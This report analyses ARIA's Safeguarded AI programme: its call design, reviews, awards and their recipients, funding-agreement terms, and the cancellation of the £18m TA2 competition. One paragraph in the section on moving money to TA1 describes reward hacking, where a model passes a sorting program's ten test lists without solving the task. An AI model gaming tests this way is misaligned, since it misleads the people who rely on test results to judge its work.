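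A conditional promise of outside money is weaker evidence of a good plan than money already at risk, since a backer who risks millions has presumably examined the plan. A backer who pays only if ARIA approves the bid may leave the hard examination to ARIA, while ARIA treats the promise as a sign of quality. The requirement also favoured founders who already knew wealthy donors or had a large company behind them. ARIA asked bidders how they would raise money without compromising their governance, but a new team with a good answer and no contacts would still have failed to qualify.

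### Who could enter Phase 2, and whether anyone had to win

Teams without Phase 1 money could bid for the £18m on the same terms. This protected ARIA in case it had missed a strong team in Phase 1, when it chose from four-page applications. ARIA's April 2025 call already included all the questions for Phase 2, so an unfunded team had almost six months to answer them. A team that missed the April deadline could submit three pages by mid-August and, if ARIA approved, meet the programme's leaders. ARIA also reserved the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plans with competing teams, unless that team persuaded it not to.

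Under these rules, the Phase 1 winners had one clear advantage: they were paid while they prepared their Phase 2 bids. This mattered most to people starting from nothing, who would otherwise have had to write up to 50 pages, recruit researchers and find £3.6m in their spare time. An established company could cover the cost of a bid itself. Phase 2 was formally open to everyone, but without the small grants, probably few teams without money of their own could have bid.

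ARIA warned applicants that it "may choose to fund zero teams". This option made the first phase more useful, because ARIA could use the bids to judge whether the best team was good enough to fund, as well as which team was best. Phase 1 cost about one-eighteenth of the planned £18m award, so it would have been worth the money if it gave ARIA even a 6 per cent chance of avoiding a failed award. This assumes that ARIA could spend the saved money well elsewhere.

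Applicants bore more of the risk. Besides the funding promises, ARIA ideally wanted letters from researchers agreeing to join if the bid succeeded. A team could do all of this well and still be left with only a plan, although teams with Phase 1 grants had been paid for their time.

The design was better suited to testing founders than to testing the research, because the output of Phase 1 was in effect the application for Phase 2. Teams only had to test how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on each metric they proposed, as a baseline for later progress. A persuasive document might show that a team understood the problem and could attract staff and money, but it could not show that a neural network would learn to produce usable proof certificates.

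Putting off the £18m decision until the end of 2025 let ARIA watch another year of progress in general-purpose AI before committing itself, although a winner would then have had only two years to do the work. Rapid progress of this kind ended the plan, but Phase 1 was not mainly designed to detect it. Only one of the five technical questions required bidders to forecast their results over those two years, allowing for the improvement in AI that would happen anyway. Their answers were due on 1 October 2025, the month before ARIA cancelled the competition.

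## How proposals are reviewed and who is chosen

ARIA cancelled the original TA2 before picking a winner, but it signed agreements with bidders for the other parts of the programme. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* divides the process into four steps: a concept paper, a full proposal, review and selection, and the negotiation of an agreement. ARIA publishes the criteria that reviewers will score in each call, but teams can't know in advance how the Programme Director will weigh the scores, because that depends partly on who else applies.

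### From concept paper to recommendation

The concept paper is at most three pages long and includes a rough cost estimate. ARIA's reviewers judge whether the idea is relevant and feasible, then encourage or discourage a full proposal, which the team can submit either way. Most of ARIA's programme calls include this step, but it would have saved Safeguarded AI's applicants little work, since the full proposals for TA1.1 and TA1.4 were only four pages long.

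A full proposal covers the project, the team, the budget, intellectual property and possible conflicts of interest. ARIA screens each proposal before anyone assesses the science, and rejects any that fail. According to its FAQ page, ARIA verifies the applicants' identity, looks for national security risks and checks for conflicts of interest. It does not accept applications from its staff, their family members, or any organisation in which one of them is a director or a "person of significant control" (the term in British company law for someone who owns or controls a large part of a company).

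Technical experts from inside and outside ARIA then assess the remaining bids, and ARIA scores each one against the criteria in the call. The outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and may not use what they read. ARIA also checks them for conflicts of interest and excludes anyone who has one. Deciding what counts as a conflict is harder in a field as small as applied category theory, where many qualified reviewers have probably written papers with one of the bidders. ARIA's public guidance doesn't define a conflict for reviewers or explain when a Programme Director must step aside because a former colleague has applied.

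An interview is not one of ARIA's standard steps, but some calls add one, as the seed round of 2025 did.

The Programme Director then recommends a set of projects and must justify it to colleagues, a step ARIA requires for consistency and fairness. The guidance doesn't identify these colleagues, and ARIA has not published how often they reject a recommendation. Members of ARIA's board and its advisers take no part in the decision and cannot see the proposals. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, the chair calls scrutiny of "how and why we deploy the funds we do" one of the board's most important jobs. Without access to the proposals, the board can examine the pattern of awards but can't compare winning and losing bids.

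ARIA tells the chosen teams that they have won, subject to due diligence and negotiation. It expects the Programme Director to speak to each lead researcher within 10 working days and both sides to sign within eight weeks.

### Why a lower score can win

ARIA expects good proposals to "spike", meaning they are outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. It chooses the winners as a set, considering the programme's goals, the balance of the portfolio and the diversity of the applicants, so the highest-scoring proposals don't automatically win.

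In an invented example, a Programme Director has four bids and can afford three awards. Reviewers have scored each bid out of five on each of four criteria.

| Invented bid | Problem it tackles | Importance | Originality | Team | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Modelling chance | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | Modelling chance | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | Modelling physical processes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
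| D | Checking proofs quickly | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

The director recommends A, C and D, although A, B and C have the highest average scores. Funding A, B and C would give the programme two teams modelling chance and none working on proof checking, which the other teams need. During negotiation, the director asks D to hire an experienced engineer. B loses to D despite having a much higher average, but would have won if A had not applied.

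This approach suits a programme whose parts have to fit together, and it protects unusual bids that a simple average would eliminate. But the director can decide what counts as a gap after reading the bids. ARIA was open about this when bidders to Scaling Trust, its programme on secure dealings between AI agents, asked how it would balance short-term and long-term work. It told them to propose what most excited them, and said that during the review "we'll know how this all meshes together".

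ARIA reviews bids to its current rolling cybersecurity call in quarterly batches, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. This makes it harder to compare all the bids with one another, because a better bid may arrive after ARIA has funded a similar one from an earlier batch.

### What counts as a benefit to the UK

ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, but it can make an exception for a foreign project that would increase the programme's overall benefit. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's question-and-answer document for bidders, sets out the test more fully and treats "Benefit to UK" as a scored criterion.

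Teams already in the UK have a strong case under that criterion if they will spend more than half of the project's costs there. So do foreign teams with a credible plan to set up in the UK and spend more than half of the costs there during the programme. ARIA's general rules don't require a new UK subsidiary to exist before funding starts.

Other foreign applicants have to show that their project would make the programme more valuable to Britain. They can either commit to a direct benefit to the British economy, science or quality of life, in proportion to the award, or show that they would supply something essential that no comparable British team could. ARIA compares such a bid with the next best proposal from a British team.

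ARIA offers foreign applicants an online tool for finding partners, may introduce those who submit a concept paper to a British collaborator, and will pay reasonable visa and relocation costs. The main weakness of the test is that ARIA scores a plan before it knows whether the team will carry it out. For example, if a foreign team promises to open a London office in its second year, ARIA has to decide on the award before it knows whether the office will open.

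### Who won the money

ARIA names the winning teams on its website and publishes the value of agreements above £25,000 in quarterly lists. The lists give the programme but not the Technical Area, so the figures below depend on matching names, dates and project lengths. Each figure is the award's initial value, including any VAT. The countries are where the lead organisations appear to be registered.

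| Part | Awards expected | Awards identified | University | Company | Non-profit | Individual | Led from abroad | Size of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | 10–16 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | At least 4 | £51,560 to £682,000 where known |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 Software | 3–6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | £1.1m to £4.0m |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical | 2–6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | £34,272 to £1.15m |
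| TA3 Applications | About 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | £119,189 to £818,134 |

**TA1.1** has the most teams, six more than the top of ARIA's range. ARIA's programme page lists 13 projects led from British universities, two from Tallinn University of Technology and one from the University of Pisa. The rest are led by two small companies, two non-profits and two independent researchers. The University of Oxford received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for its three projects. ARIA (2024) recorded a smaller grant of £51,560 to an individual for a year's work. If ARIA kept to its £3.5m budget, the average award was about £159,000 and Oxford received 29 per cent of the money.

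The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that TA3 funded nine teams, all in the UK and two of them led by Oxford. The supply-chain start-up HASH signed first, in December 2024, and received the largest award, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). The January to March edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists eight more awards that fit the call, including £119,189 for the clinical-trials company Lindus Health. The nine awards totalled £4.8m, against a budget of £5.4m.

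ARIA divided about £3.1m unevenly among six teams in TA1.4. The University of Warwick received £1.15m to study how to combine people's differing preferences about safety, according to the April to June edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI received £34,272 for a project on making AI follow the law. Four of the teams were foreign non-profits, but the two British universities, Warwick and Birmingham, received 56 per cent of the money.

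The software awards were much larger. The July to September edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) includes £4.0m for Obsidian Systems, £3.2m for Ink & Switch and £3.0m for HASH. Topos Research UK received £1.4m and its American counterpart, the Topos Institute, £1.1m. These five contracts total £12.8m, and 65 per cent of that went to American organisations. Two smaller awards from the same summer, to Adjoint Labs and University College London, may also be software awards, because they would bring the total to almost exactly the £14.2m ARIA had offered.

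Across the three software, social and applications calls, foreign organisations received about 47 per cent of the award value in the table. In 2026, journalists investigated ARIA's awards to US firms. The lists don't show whether these projects passed the UK-benefit test, because they record who received the money and not where it was spent. That can differ from the recipient's home country, since an American company could do most of its work in Britain and a British one could subcontract work abroad.

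The lists also include two awards that were probably planning grants for the original TA2, whose second phase was open only to non-profit hosts. In July 2025 ARIA awarded £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding, each for three months. There may have been others. The lists show no award for the new TA2 up to the end of June 2026.

The same lists help show what the opportunity seeds cost. Between April and September 2025, ARIA listed 13 awards under Mathematics for Safe AI, worth £4.4m in total and ranging from £87,889 to just under the £500,000 limit. Three went to Ashgro Inc, which isn't named in ARIA's list of seed projects, so the organisation that receives the money is not always the team doing the work.

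ARIA's call pages and quarterly lists don't include the number of applicants for any of these competitions, so people outside ARIA can't tell how many bids the 22 theory awards were chosen from.

### The Programme Director's discretion

A single decision-maker can move quickly. ARIA signed its first TA3 agreement 11 weeks after bids closed, its first TA1.4 agreement after 12 weeks and its first full software contracts after 14. The slowest agreements in the three calls took about 21 weeks. A director who designed the whole programme is also well placed to judge whether a theory project will produce something the software teams can use, which would probably have been harder for a panel that ranked each bid separately.

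The director could favour people whose work and outlook are already familiar, and some of ARIA's criteria leave room for this. ARIA told Scaling Trust bidders that it cares how exciting a proposal is and how "value-aligned" the team is with the programme. People who attend a director's workshops before a call opens are also more likely to learn what the director wants. Under ARIA's 2026 FAQ, staff can't meet potential applicants one-to-one while a call is open, but this rule doesn't appear in an earlier version from about 2024.

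Several names recur among the winners. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham is named on a TA1.1 project, a TA1.4 project and a seed. HASH won money in TA3 and again for software. Both Topos organisations were already receiving research money from ARIA when they won software contracts. But the two largest software contracts went to Obsidian Systems and Ink & Switch, neither of which appears on ARIA's list of theory projects or among the TA3 awards. Repeat winners are also likely in a field with few specialists. ARIA does not publish the number or quality of losing bids, which would help show whether the repeat awards reflect favouritism or a shortage of specialists.

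ARIA made its largest discretionary decisions after the competitions. In the first half of 2026 it amended several existing agreements, after deciding to move the original TA2's £18m into TA1. The figures come from the January to March and April to June editions of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026).

| Recipient | Value before 2026 | Value by June 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH (agreement of December 2024) | £818,134 | £6,508,662 | 8.0 |
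| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | £4,915,284 | 1.5 |
| Galois | £177,006 | £3,384,131 | 19.1 |
| Topos Research UK (grant) | £475,146 | £1,925,340 | 4.1 |
| University of Birmingham | £623,522 | £1,509,790 | 2.4 |

These five agreements grew from £5.3m to £18.2m in total. ARIA added £5.7m to HASH's agreement, which is more than any single award from the software competition. HASH also has the separate £3.0m software contract, and will receive about £9.5m if both agreements run in full, equivalent to 16 per cent of the programme's budget. Galois had won its original money as an opportunity seed, under a call that limited each project to £500,000.

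ARIA lists the increases as amendments to existing agreements and mentions no new competition for them. Unless it ran a contest that it did not list, a rival company could not have bid for HASH's extra £5.7m. ARIA had good reasons to build on existing agreements, because it had watched these teams work for months, which is better evidence than a four-page bid, and the programme had less than two years left. Under ARIA's FAQ, however, "open and transparent competition" is the default for choosing recipients. Large amendments can formally meet that rule because the first award was competitive, even when most of the money is awarded without competition.

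ARIA can also make a direct award, without a competition, if its internal commercial rules allow. It has done this on a small scale in Safeguarded AI. In October 2024 it gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank, a six-month contract worth £85,560. In spring 2025 it planned a £25,000 direct award for a report on how to design an organisation that develops artificial general intelligence.

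The quarterly lists show that secondment ties some of ARIA's staff to its recipients. Five of the 51 people working at ARIA in December 2024 were on secondment. In early 2025 ARIA was paying the universities of Cambridge and Newcastle for seconded staff, and in the same quarter it awarded Cambridge four grants in other programmes. The bar on bids from organisations connected to staff doesn't cover this case, because a seconded academic is not normally a director of the university. Among other safeguards, ARIA still checks for conflicts at screening, excludes conflicted reviewers and requires the Programme Director to justify each choice. Neither university leads any of the Safeguarded AI projects identified here, and the lists contain no evidence that a secondee influenced an award.

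### What losing bidders learn

ARIA has reduced the feedback it gives to unsuccessful applicants. In the earlier version of its FAQ, ARIA acknowledged that feedback was important to them and said the amount would depend on the stage a bid had reached and the number of applications. Some applicants might receive comments on their own bid, and others only a summary of themes common to many bids. That version is undated, but ARIA wrote it before recruiting its second group of Programme Directors, who started in April 2025.

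The newer version was written before August 2026, since it describes that month's recruitment of a third group as still to come. In it, ARIA says it is "not able to provide feedback on unsuccessful applications". ARIA probably changed its policy between the two versions, so some unsuccessful applicants to Safeguarded AI's early calls may have received comments that applicants today would not. Applicants can still get a reaction to a concept paper in calls that use one.

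ARIA doesn't explain the change. A likely reason is the volume of bids. The agency has few staff for the number of programmes it runs, and writing useful comments on every rejected bid would take its experts away from the projects they fund. The change mainly hurts newcomers, who, unlike applicants who know the field's leading researchers, have nobody to ask informally what went wrong. ARIA also encourages unsuccessful applicants to return only with a materially different proposal, or to try another programme. In the invented example, team B would not learn that its work was good and that it lost because another team had proposed something similar, so it might abandon a sound idea.

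A bidder who suspects a mistake also has no obvious place to complain. In the TA1.4 notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts, ARIA wrote "See the ARIA Act 2022" in the space for the body that reviews disputes.

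## What a funded team signs

A team that ARIA selects must sign a funding agreement before it receives any money. Before signing, it must pass further checks, agree on its work and budget with the Programme Director, and accept ARIA's standard terms. ARIA publishes templates of its agreements, so teams can read most of the terms before they bid.

### From selection to signature

In its call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, ARIA allowed 15 working days for the first conversation between the Programme Director and the lead researcher, instead of the usual 10, but kept its usual target of eight weeks for signing. In that time the two sides agree the activities, milestones and budget while ARIA carries out due diligence. ARIA does not publish a full list of these checks. It may ask for more information, and it considers the complexity of the work, the sum involved and any particular risks. The team must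 also supply a monthly breakdown of its costs.

If a foreign team has promised to open an office or do some of the work in Britain, the promise becomes part of the agreement, so ARIA can treat breaking it as a breach.

In the software call, ARIA planned to tell bidders the result on 7 May 2025 and for work to begin in early June, but the eight weeks for signing ran until 2 July, so work could start before a contract was signed. In such cases ARIA can use a letter of intent, under which it pays for early work and later counts the money towards the full award. It signed its first full software contracts about ten weeks after the planned notification date.

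Without such a letter, a team that starts early may not recover its costs. In its earlier guidance on eligible costs, ARIA (2025) said it would consider covering essential preparation, such as securing key staff, if it had approved the spending in writing beforehand. The current version (ARIA, 2026) lists all costs from before the official start date as ineligible, although ARIA can still agree exceptions in writing.

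### Grant or contract

ARIA has four standard agreements. Which one a team signs depends on who is doing the work and how close the work is to practical use. ARIA measures this closeness in technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system).

| Recipient | Type of work | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| University or other body not acting as an enterprise | TRL 1–6 | Standard grant |
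| Enterprise | Basic research, TRL 1–3 | Basic research grant |
| Enterprise | More mature research, TRL 3–6 | Research contract |
| Individual outside any organisation | Any funded research | Individual grant |

An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, whatever their legal form, so a charity can be one. A university usually isn't one when it does academic research, but is one when it does commercial research for a drug company.

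ARIA designed this framework to comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which restricts public money that gives particular enterprises an advantage. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) assumes that the funded work is not an economic activity. If that is wrong and the law requires it, ARIA will stop payment and may ask for money back. Under ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), a company does research at ARIA's direction and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes. ARIA receives rights in return, which probably makes the payment easier to defend as a purchase. According to ARIA's quarterly list, HASH, Ink & Switch and Galois hold research contracts, and the University of Birmingham holds a grant.

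Both templates date from October 2024. ARIA was still using the standard grant letter in August 2025, when it offered Southern Cross University a grant for cloud research in another programme (ARIA's *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world*, 2025). Each template has a space for negotiated amendments, so a Safeguarded AI team may have signed terms that differ from the standard ones.

### Payment, reports and audit

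ARIA pays in arrears, so a team spends the money first and then claims its actual costs, with evidence for every item above £100. ARIA usually pays quarterly but may agree to pay monthly to help with cash flow. Under the grant template, teams submit claims by the fifth working day after each period ends, and ARIA pays within 30 days of approving them.

ARIA seems to pay some companies more often than universities. Ink & Switch received five payments between 20 January and 19 May 2026, according to the payment lists for January to March and April to June. Newcastle and Northumbria universities each received two, one in early February and one in late April.

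Each agreement sets out "Agreed Outputs", each with a date and a way of measuring it. An opportunity seed has two or three. Teams report progress every quarter, and those receiving more than £500,000 must also write a project plan and explain how they will manage their code and data.

The programme team then gives each project a colour. Green means exceptional progress, amber means credible progress with known uncertainties, and red means serious problems threaten the project's goals. ARIA expects many projects to spend much of their time at amber and does not regard it as a bad mark. This makes it easier for a team to admit difficulties, but a team rated amber can infer little from the rating about whether its funding is safe.

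ARIA estimates that reporting takes two to four hours a quarter, plus a one-hour meeting. The estimate probably excludes collecting receipts. Grant recipients also need an independent accountant to certify their spending after each financial year and again when the project ends, although they can include the fee in their budget. Companies on contracts don't need this certificate. ARIA can audit either kind of recipient for up to seven years after the project.

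ARIA and the team must agree on the announcement of an award. ARIA can publish a summary of the agreement with confidential details removed. Teams must notify ARIA before publishing results, ideally 30 days ahead and always at least 48 hours ahead. This gives ARIA time to discuss whether to file a patent first, but doesn't give it a veto over publication.

### Changing or ending the work

ARIA has more power than the team to change a project. After a review, it can propose a larger or smaller budget, redefine the outputs or require the team to fix a problem. Both sides must sign any change to the agreement, but the team can't unreasonably refuse one that ARIA requests. A team would probably struggle to refuse if ARIA wanted to drop one of four outputs and the budget for it. It would have a better case for refusing if ARIA wanted all four outputs for half the money. When a company on a contract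 asks for a change, ARIA can refuse and hold the company to the original plan.

Under a contract, ARIA can suspend payment if it reasonably considers progress unsatisfactory or if reports are missing. A company whose payments are suspended for poor progress can also stop work. If the two sides can't agree on a way forward, or the suspension lasts two months, the contract ends automatically. Under a grant, ARIA can suspend payment after a serious breach, an insolvency or a failure to start within 30 days of the agreed date. It must give the recipient a chance to fix the problem if possible.

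Either side can also end a grant or contract on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. If ARIA ends a grant this way, it covers "Unavoidable Costs", which are mainly the costs of cancelling subcontracts. It covers normal redundancy terms only for staff who were hired for the project and are named in the agreement, and the recipient pays for any other redundancies. If ARIA has agreed to fund a full PhD, it keeps paying the student after the project ends.

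The contract template seems to cite the wrong clause for these costs. It says ARIA will cover them if it ends the contract under clause 22.5, but that clause gives the company the right to leave after a breach by ARIA. ARIA's right to leave on 60 days' notice is in clause 22.6, which the grant template cites correctly. Read literally, the contract doesn't commit ARIA to paying anything for a company's cancelled subcontracts when ARIA leaves without giving a reason. ARIA probably didn't intend this, but a company would be wise to have it corrected before signing.

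### What a team can charge

ARIA reimburses salaries, materials, travel, equipment and approved subcontractors. Its current rules exclude staff bonuses and payment in shares unless it agrees to them in advance. They also limit travel expenses to £200 for a night in a London hotel, £30 for dinner, and two alcoholic drinks per person.

Teams can claim overheads such as office space and administration in three ways. They can add 25 per cent of labour costs and 5 per cent of all other costs without further justification, an option ARIA has kept since an early version of its rules (ARIA, 2023). They can use their own rate if they have evidence for it. Or they can use full economic costing, which is common in universities and assigns each project a share of the institution's spending on buildings and support. Contracts allow a profit of up to 10 per cent, but grants allow none.

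The table shows a hypothetical one-year project with the same direct costs for three kinds of recipient. In this example, the university's overheads are 70 per cent of its staff costs, and the start-up earns the maximum profit, calculated on its costs.

| | Start-up on a contract | New non-profit on a grant | University on a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £600,000 | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Other direct costs | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
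| Overheads | £150,000 + £5,000 | £150,000 + £5,000 | £420,000 |
| Profit | £85,500 | £0 | £0 |
| Total before VAT | £940,500 | £855,000 | £1,120,000 |

If the start-up had to charge 20 per cent VAT, its total would rise to £1,128,600. ARIA cannot reclaim VAT, so the maximum sum in each agreement includes it. The university costs the most here because it can show higher overheads. ARIA pays universities their full economic cost partly because some are less able than others to subsidise research from other income.

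ARIA does not normally pay to set up a new organisation, and its list of excluded costs includes legal fees and a website. This rule appears in the 2025 guidance but not the 2023 version. Phase 1 of the original TA2 was an exception.

### Who owns the results

The team normally owns whatever it creates and keeps the rights to anything it brought to the project. Neither template gives ARIA shares in the recipient, but ARIA gets other benefits that depend on the template.

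| | Standard grant | Research contract |
|---|---|---|
| Use by ARIA | Can use reports and outputs internally to shape its programmes | Free licence for internal, non-commercial use in its programmes |
| Commercial use abroad | An extra 25% on what the recipient earns from the results | 0.25% of relevant sales for 10 years, up to 20 times the contract's value |
| Sales to the UK government | At a price no higher than other customers pay | At a discount until the savings reach twice the contract's value |
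| Results left unused | ARIA may ask for them if the recipient seeks its help | ARIA can demand ownership after eight years |

If a university licenses a result to an American company for 2 per cent of the company's sales, the university must charge a further 0.5 per cent and pass that to ARIA. A foreign company that produced the same result under its own £2m contract would owe ARIA 0.25 per cent, and only on the share of its sales that comes from the result. On £50m of such sales a year, the company would pay ARIA £125,000. Its payments would reach the £40m limit after £16bn of such sales.

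The two templates also define a foreign recipient differently. The grant template goes by where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, while the contract template goes by where the recipient itself is incorporated. Under a contract, the British subsidiary of an American firm would therefore owe nothing on its own sales, but the American parent would owe the fee if the subsidiary licensed the results to it. A company with a basic research grant has separate commercial terms, which ARIA (2024) includes in case the work leads to a product.

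ARIA limits what universities can take from spin-out companies, on the grounds that it has already paid the full cost of the research. In return for giving a company the rights to ARIA-funded results, a university can hold up to 10 per cent of the company's shares before outside investment. Alternatively, it can charge a royalty on sales once they pass £50m, capped at between 0.5 and 2 per cent depending on the product's profit margin. The university must also give interested inventors the first chance to negotiate for the rights.

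Most of these terms have little effect in TA1, where results must be open. Under the TA1.2 and TA1.3 call, teams must release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let anyone reuse it, even in commercial products. Other work carries a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, and teams must promise not to use their patents aggressively. A university that gives its code away earns no licence fee, so it owes ARIA nothing under the 25 per cent term.

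The standard contract fits this policy less well. If a foreign company sold a product built on its own TA1 code, it would owe ARIA 0.25 per cent of the relevant sales, while a rival that downloaded the same code would owe nothing. This would apply to Ink & Switch, an American company, unless ARIA amended the clause. The commercial terms make more sense for applications projects, where teams could keep their models and control systems private.

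### The 12-month decision in TA1.2 and TA1.3

The software projects would reach a go/no-go point after 12 months. Teams that passed would continue and might expand their work, while ARIA would close any project that had no workable way forward. ARIA could already stop a project on 60 days' notice, so the go/no-go point adds little legal power. It is useful because ARIA has to decide by a known date and teams know in advance what ARIA will assess.

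ARIA doesn't appear to have published the outcome. The best evidence is that on 21 April 2026 it added £1.7m to Ink & Switch's software contract for extra work, without extending the contract's length. ARIA is unlikely to have done this if it expected to drop the company a few months later, so Ink & Switch probably passed or was on course to. HASH received a larger increase that month, but ARIA added it to the company's TA3 agreement, so it isn't evidence about HASH's software work.

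The lists may not show what happened to the other teams. They include an amendment only if it is worth more than half of the original agreement, so a team that passed and kept to its planned budget would not appear. The latest list also stops at the end of June 2026, when teams that signed between July and September 2025 may not have reached their 12-month point.

ARIA reports paying Obsidian Systems about £196,000 between January and March 2026, or £65,000 a month. If ARIA had spread the £4.0m contract evenly over its full length, it would have paid more than £130,000 a month. The comparison is rough because ARIA's list leaves out payments below £25,000. Either the first stage was deliberately small or the work began slowly. In both cases, most of the money was probably still unspent when the decision was due, and so depended on it.

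### How the terms suit different recipients

The terms suit universities best. Universities can recover their full costs, and most can pay salaries while they wait for ARIA's money. But they give up some income from spin-outs. If a key researcher moves, the university has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant to another organisation. If ARIA rejects the proposal, it can end the grant on 30 days' notice.

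Start-ups can earn a profit and keep their results, but they take on more legal risk. They must pay subcontractors within 30 days of a valid invoice, even if ARIA hasn't paid them yet. They must also protect ARIA against certain third-party claims, such as a claim that their software infringes a patent. A company's liability to ARIA is normally limited to the value of the contract, but the limit doesn't apply to these claims, so a company with a £500,000 contract could owe much more unless ARIA's own negligence or breach caused the claim. ARIA can also end the contract if it reasonably believes that a takeover would harm the project or raise national security concerns, which could complicate a sale of the company.

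A new non-profit is likely to find the terms hardest, mainly because of the delay in payment. The non-profit in the budget above spends about £71,000 a month. If it began in April and claimed quarterly, it would send its first claim in early July. Even if ARIA approved the claim within a week, the money might not arrive until mid-August, after the non-profit had spent more than £300,000. If it claimed monthly, it would spend about £175,000 before the first payment. It would need ARIA's written consent to borrow against the grant, and ARIA does not normally reimburse interest. The grant includes no profit from which to build a reserve.

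Donations could help, but ARIA can suspend or end a grant if the recipient takes money from a donor whose activities ARIA thinks would damage its reputation. The contract template has no equivalent rule. A new group could avoid some of these problems by asking an established organisation to hold the grant. Ashgro Inc may have held grants for some of the seed teams, which would explain its three awards.

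## Cancelling and reopening calls in mid-programme

ARIA can end a funded project on 60 days' notice. Its largest cancellation in Safeguarded AI was the £18m competition for the original TA2, which it stopped before choosing a winner, so it had no funding agreement to end and no recipient's costs to cover. It then dropped the planned second phase of TA3, and in May 2026 it opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects.

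### How ARIA stopped the £18m competition

David Dalrymple, then the Programme Director, gives the most detailed account in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told his technical specialist Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no team. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him. Dalrymple mentions no committee or outside review, although ARIA may have recorded the decision more formally than he describes.

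The winning team would have spent two years developing AI that could write models and proofs. This was worth £18m only if general-purpose AI was unlikely to gain the same abilities in that time. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also exceeded expectations. He was relying on a trend across four or five models, which is stronger evidence than one impressive release.

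Other results support his forecast for software. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language for verified software, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. But the benchmark doesn't test whether models can produce certificates for neural networks that control physical systems, which ARIA had also wanted from the original TA2. The case for leaving the work to general-purpose AI is therefore weaker for physical systems such as power grids than for software.

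Stopping early also had a drawback, because ARIA had paid teams to write detailed plans and an excellent plan might have changed Dalrymple's mind. He probably knew what the main contenders would propose, since ARIA had offered each paid team at least two meetings with him, but he may have known little about the teams that entered without Phase 1 money.

ARIA hasn't published the date of the decision. It most likely made the decision in late September or October 2025, and the announcement came in November. In its call, ARIA set a deadline of 1 October, scheduled the review for 27 October and promised results on 17 November, though elsewhere in the document it gave December. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple places the conversation "so close to applications closing", which could mean just before or just after the deadline. He was also still predicting the outcome, so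 he had probably not finished reviewing the bids.

The date matters to the bidders because ARIA could have told them before they submitted if it decided in September. If it decided in October, it already had their bids and stopped without completing the selection. Either way, the teams had done most of the work.

### How the £18m reached TA1

ARIA moved the money to TA1 and broadened what the tools were for. They were originally meant to check AI controllers of physical systems. Dalrymple now wanted them to also verify software and hardware, make groups of AI agents easier to audit, and handle less formal kinds of knowledge.

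He also expected AI companies to use the tools for training. If developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, the model can learn to pass those tests without solving the problem. For example, a model asked for a sorting program might write one that works only on the ten test lists. A proof has to cover every list, so a model rewarded by a proof checker has far less room to cheat. Better models would in turn make the tools more useful. Under this plan, progress at the large AI companies helps ARIA's investment, whereas it would have made the original TA2 redundant.

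ARIA seems to have put much of the money into larger agreements with existing teams. Its list of calls in November 2026 includes no new TA1 competition after the cancellation, yet in May Ammann described TA1 as fully funded. Between January and June 2026, ARIA added about £12.9m, or 72 per cent of the £18m, to five agreements, including those of HASH, Galois and Ink & Switch. HASH's increase was added to a TA3 agreement, and ARIA may have counted it as applications work. Without it, the total is £7.3m. Smaller increases, which ARIA's quarterly lists omit, could account for some of the rest of the £18m.

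The theory teams also continued without a new competition. They were due to finish in September 2025, but in August 2026 ARIA still listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed. Before it cancelled anything, ARIA had planned a smaller second year of theory, so the continuing projects don't necessarily draw on the £18m. A closed project may have reached its agreed end.

Without a new TA1 competition, the failed bidders for the original TA2 could not bid again for the money they had originally sought.

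### Why ARIA dropped the second phase of TA3

In early 2026 ARIA announced that it would not hold the TA3 Phase 2 competition for products to run physical systems. It gave a different reason from the one for the original TA2. ARIA had designed TA3 to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI. Customers would receive, for example, a verified controller for their grid or supply chain, but no direct access to the AI that made it. This would limit misuse only if companies kept such AI off the open market. ARIA had hypothesised that companies might do this, but concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis.

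That reasoning undermines the gatekeeper as a way to contain AI, but a grid operator could still benefit from a controller with a proof. ARIA therefore put cybersecurity first, where it saw the most urgent need, and kept physical systems as a later goal. Dalrymple had also argued in November 2025 that developers can test and improve software much faster than physical infrastructure.

ARIA let the existing TA3 projects run to their planned end and said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. It has not published which teams, if any, it chose. HASH is the most likely recipient, given the large increase to its TA3 agreement in April 2026. Smaller extensions might not appear in ARIA's lists. A TA3 team without an extension could apply for cybersecurity funding, but its work on clinical trials or energy would have given it little advantage.

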